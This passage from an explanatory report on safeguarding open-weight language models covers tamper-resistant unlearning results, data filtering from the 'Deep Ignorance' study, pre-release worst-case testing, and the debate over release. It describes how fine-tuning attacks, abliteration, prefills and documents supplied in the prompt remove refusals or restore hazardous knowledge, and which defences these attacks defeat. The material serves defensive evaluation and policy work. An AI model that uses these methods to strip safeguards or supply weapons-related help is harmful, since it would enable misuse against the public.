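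The tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares the method with an earlier unlearning technique, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Hazardous subject | No safeguard | Earlier method, before attack | Earlier method, after attack | Tamper-resistant, before attack | Tamper-resistant, after attack |
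|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On average across the attacks, the new safeguard kept most of its effect, while the earlier method lost nearly all of its effect. However, the new safeguard lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which could reduce a model to the level of the previous generation. It also failed in some cases, as it was weaker against methods that train only a small set of added weights and against some learning rates that the simulated attackers hadn't used.

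The technique did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary model and 63.9% (from the results table; the text gives 61.7%) on the tamper-resistant one, which is too often for the safeguard to be of much practical use. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. The method may work better on knowledge because a model takes longer to relearn knowledge than to start complying again, which takes only a few examples.

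Later tests were less favourable even on knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left the method out of their comparisons because it was expensive and unreliable. They cite two independent evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. They also report that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques.

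### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the dangerous material out of the model's training data. Prefills, soft prompts and abliteration can only bring out what the weights contain. If the training data didn't cover a subject, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gets only uninformed answers about it.

Filtering requires finding the relevant documents among hundreds of millions. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple search then checked every training document for those terms and cleared more than 90% of the documents without further review. Documents with at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which separated hazardous material from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the filtering took about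 a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. They tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

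The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. Filtering resists tampering better than the other methods covered here because an attacker has to train the missing knowledge into the model, which takes longer than restoring knowledge that was only suppressed.

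The model can still be taught the subject. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of its training data, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker with a larger collection and more computing power could achieve. But the attacker would first need to find the material, and someone who can assemble a large collection on the subject depends less on the model.

A quicker way around the filter is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use hazardous material supplied this way, for example by a search tool. Circuit breakers helped against this, so they complement filtering. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence they tested. Supplied documents matter more now that models routinely search the web for their users.

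A developer also has to decide on filtering before an expensive training run, so it can't protect existing models. It suits subjects that depend on specialised facts, but does nothing about abusive or fraudulent messages, which a model can write with ordinary knowledge of language and people. It also removes material that legitimate biologists might want. The experimental models were small, had no training as chatbots, and stopped learning once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology test. These experiments can't show whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from related ones.

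### Testing a model before release

If somebody finds a new attack on an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall or change existing copies. Abliteration already makes it easy to remove refusals from many models, so a developer who tests the model as released learns little about the version an attacker will have a month later.

In the more informative test, the developer removes the model's refusals, trains it further on dangerous subjects as an attacker might, and measures what it can then do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* is named after the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards. If the model still can't give substantial help to somebody planning an attack, the strength of its refusals hardly matters to the decision. If it can, the developer is relying on safeguards that have repeatedly failed.

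*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) takes this approach to OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The approach doesn't seem to have been common at the time, though developers may have run tests they didn't publish. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were testing thoroughly with the safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally published no figures for its Llama models' dangerous abilities. The results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a thorough test should also give the model a search tool and relevant documents, since a model that lacks knowledge can still make good use of it when it is supplied.

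Developers also have to compare the result with what people can already get. Releasing a model slightly less capable than existing open-weight models adds little risk, even without safeguards, while releasing the first open model with a dangerous ability adds a great deal. This comparison can mislead if every developer makes it separately, because small increases in risk, each defensible compared with the previous release, can add up to a large one.

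### The gap between open and closed models

How long a dangerous ability stays behind a provider's filters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. O'Brien and colleagues gave a range of six to twelve months, based on sources from 2024. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the lag at about four months.

In 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. On either estimate of the lag, open-weight models would have matched its general ability by mid-2026. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may differ, and a developer could widen it by filtering the training data, without affecting the lag in general ability. But providers' filters apparently delay access to dangerous help by months rather than years.

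That delay is still useful because it gives governments and laboratories time to prepare and lets researchers study a model's dangerous abilities while someone can withdraw access to it.

### The case for and against release

Supporters of open release point to lower costs, wider access and less concentration of power in a few companies. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model in ways that no hosted service allows. For example, Schwinn and Geisler could correct the original claim about circuit breakers within weeks because Zou and colleagues had published their models and code. With a hosted model, outsiders would have had to rely on the developer's own account.

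Opponents answer that attackers can use the same access, that nobody can monitor how they use it, and that a release cannot be undone. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that under general tort law, a developer who makes it easy for others to cause serious harm with a model might be liable for failing to take reasonable care.

Releasing a model has real benefits and adds little danger if its worst-case abilities add little to existing ones. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, no published safeguard is reliable enough to justify release by itself. Deeper refusal training is still worth doing in both cases because it takes little effort and stops casual misuse by people who would try a prefill but not fine-tune a model. Data filtering gives more lasting protection, but developers have to choose it before they train the model.
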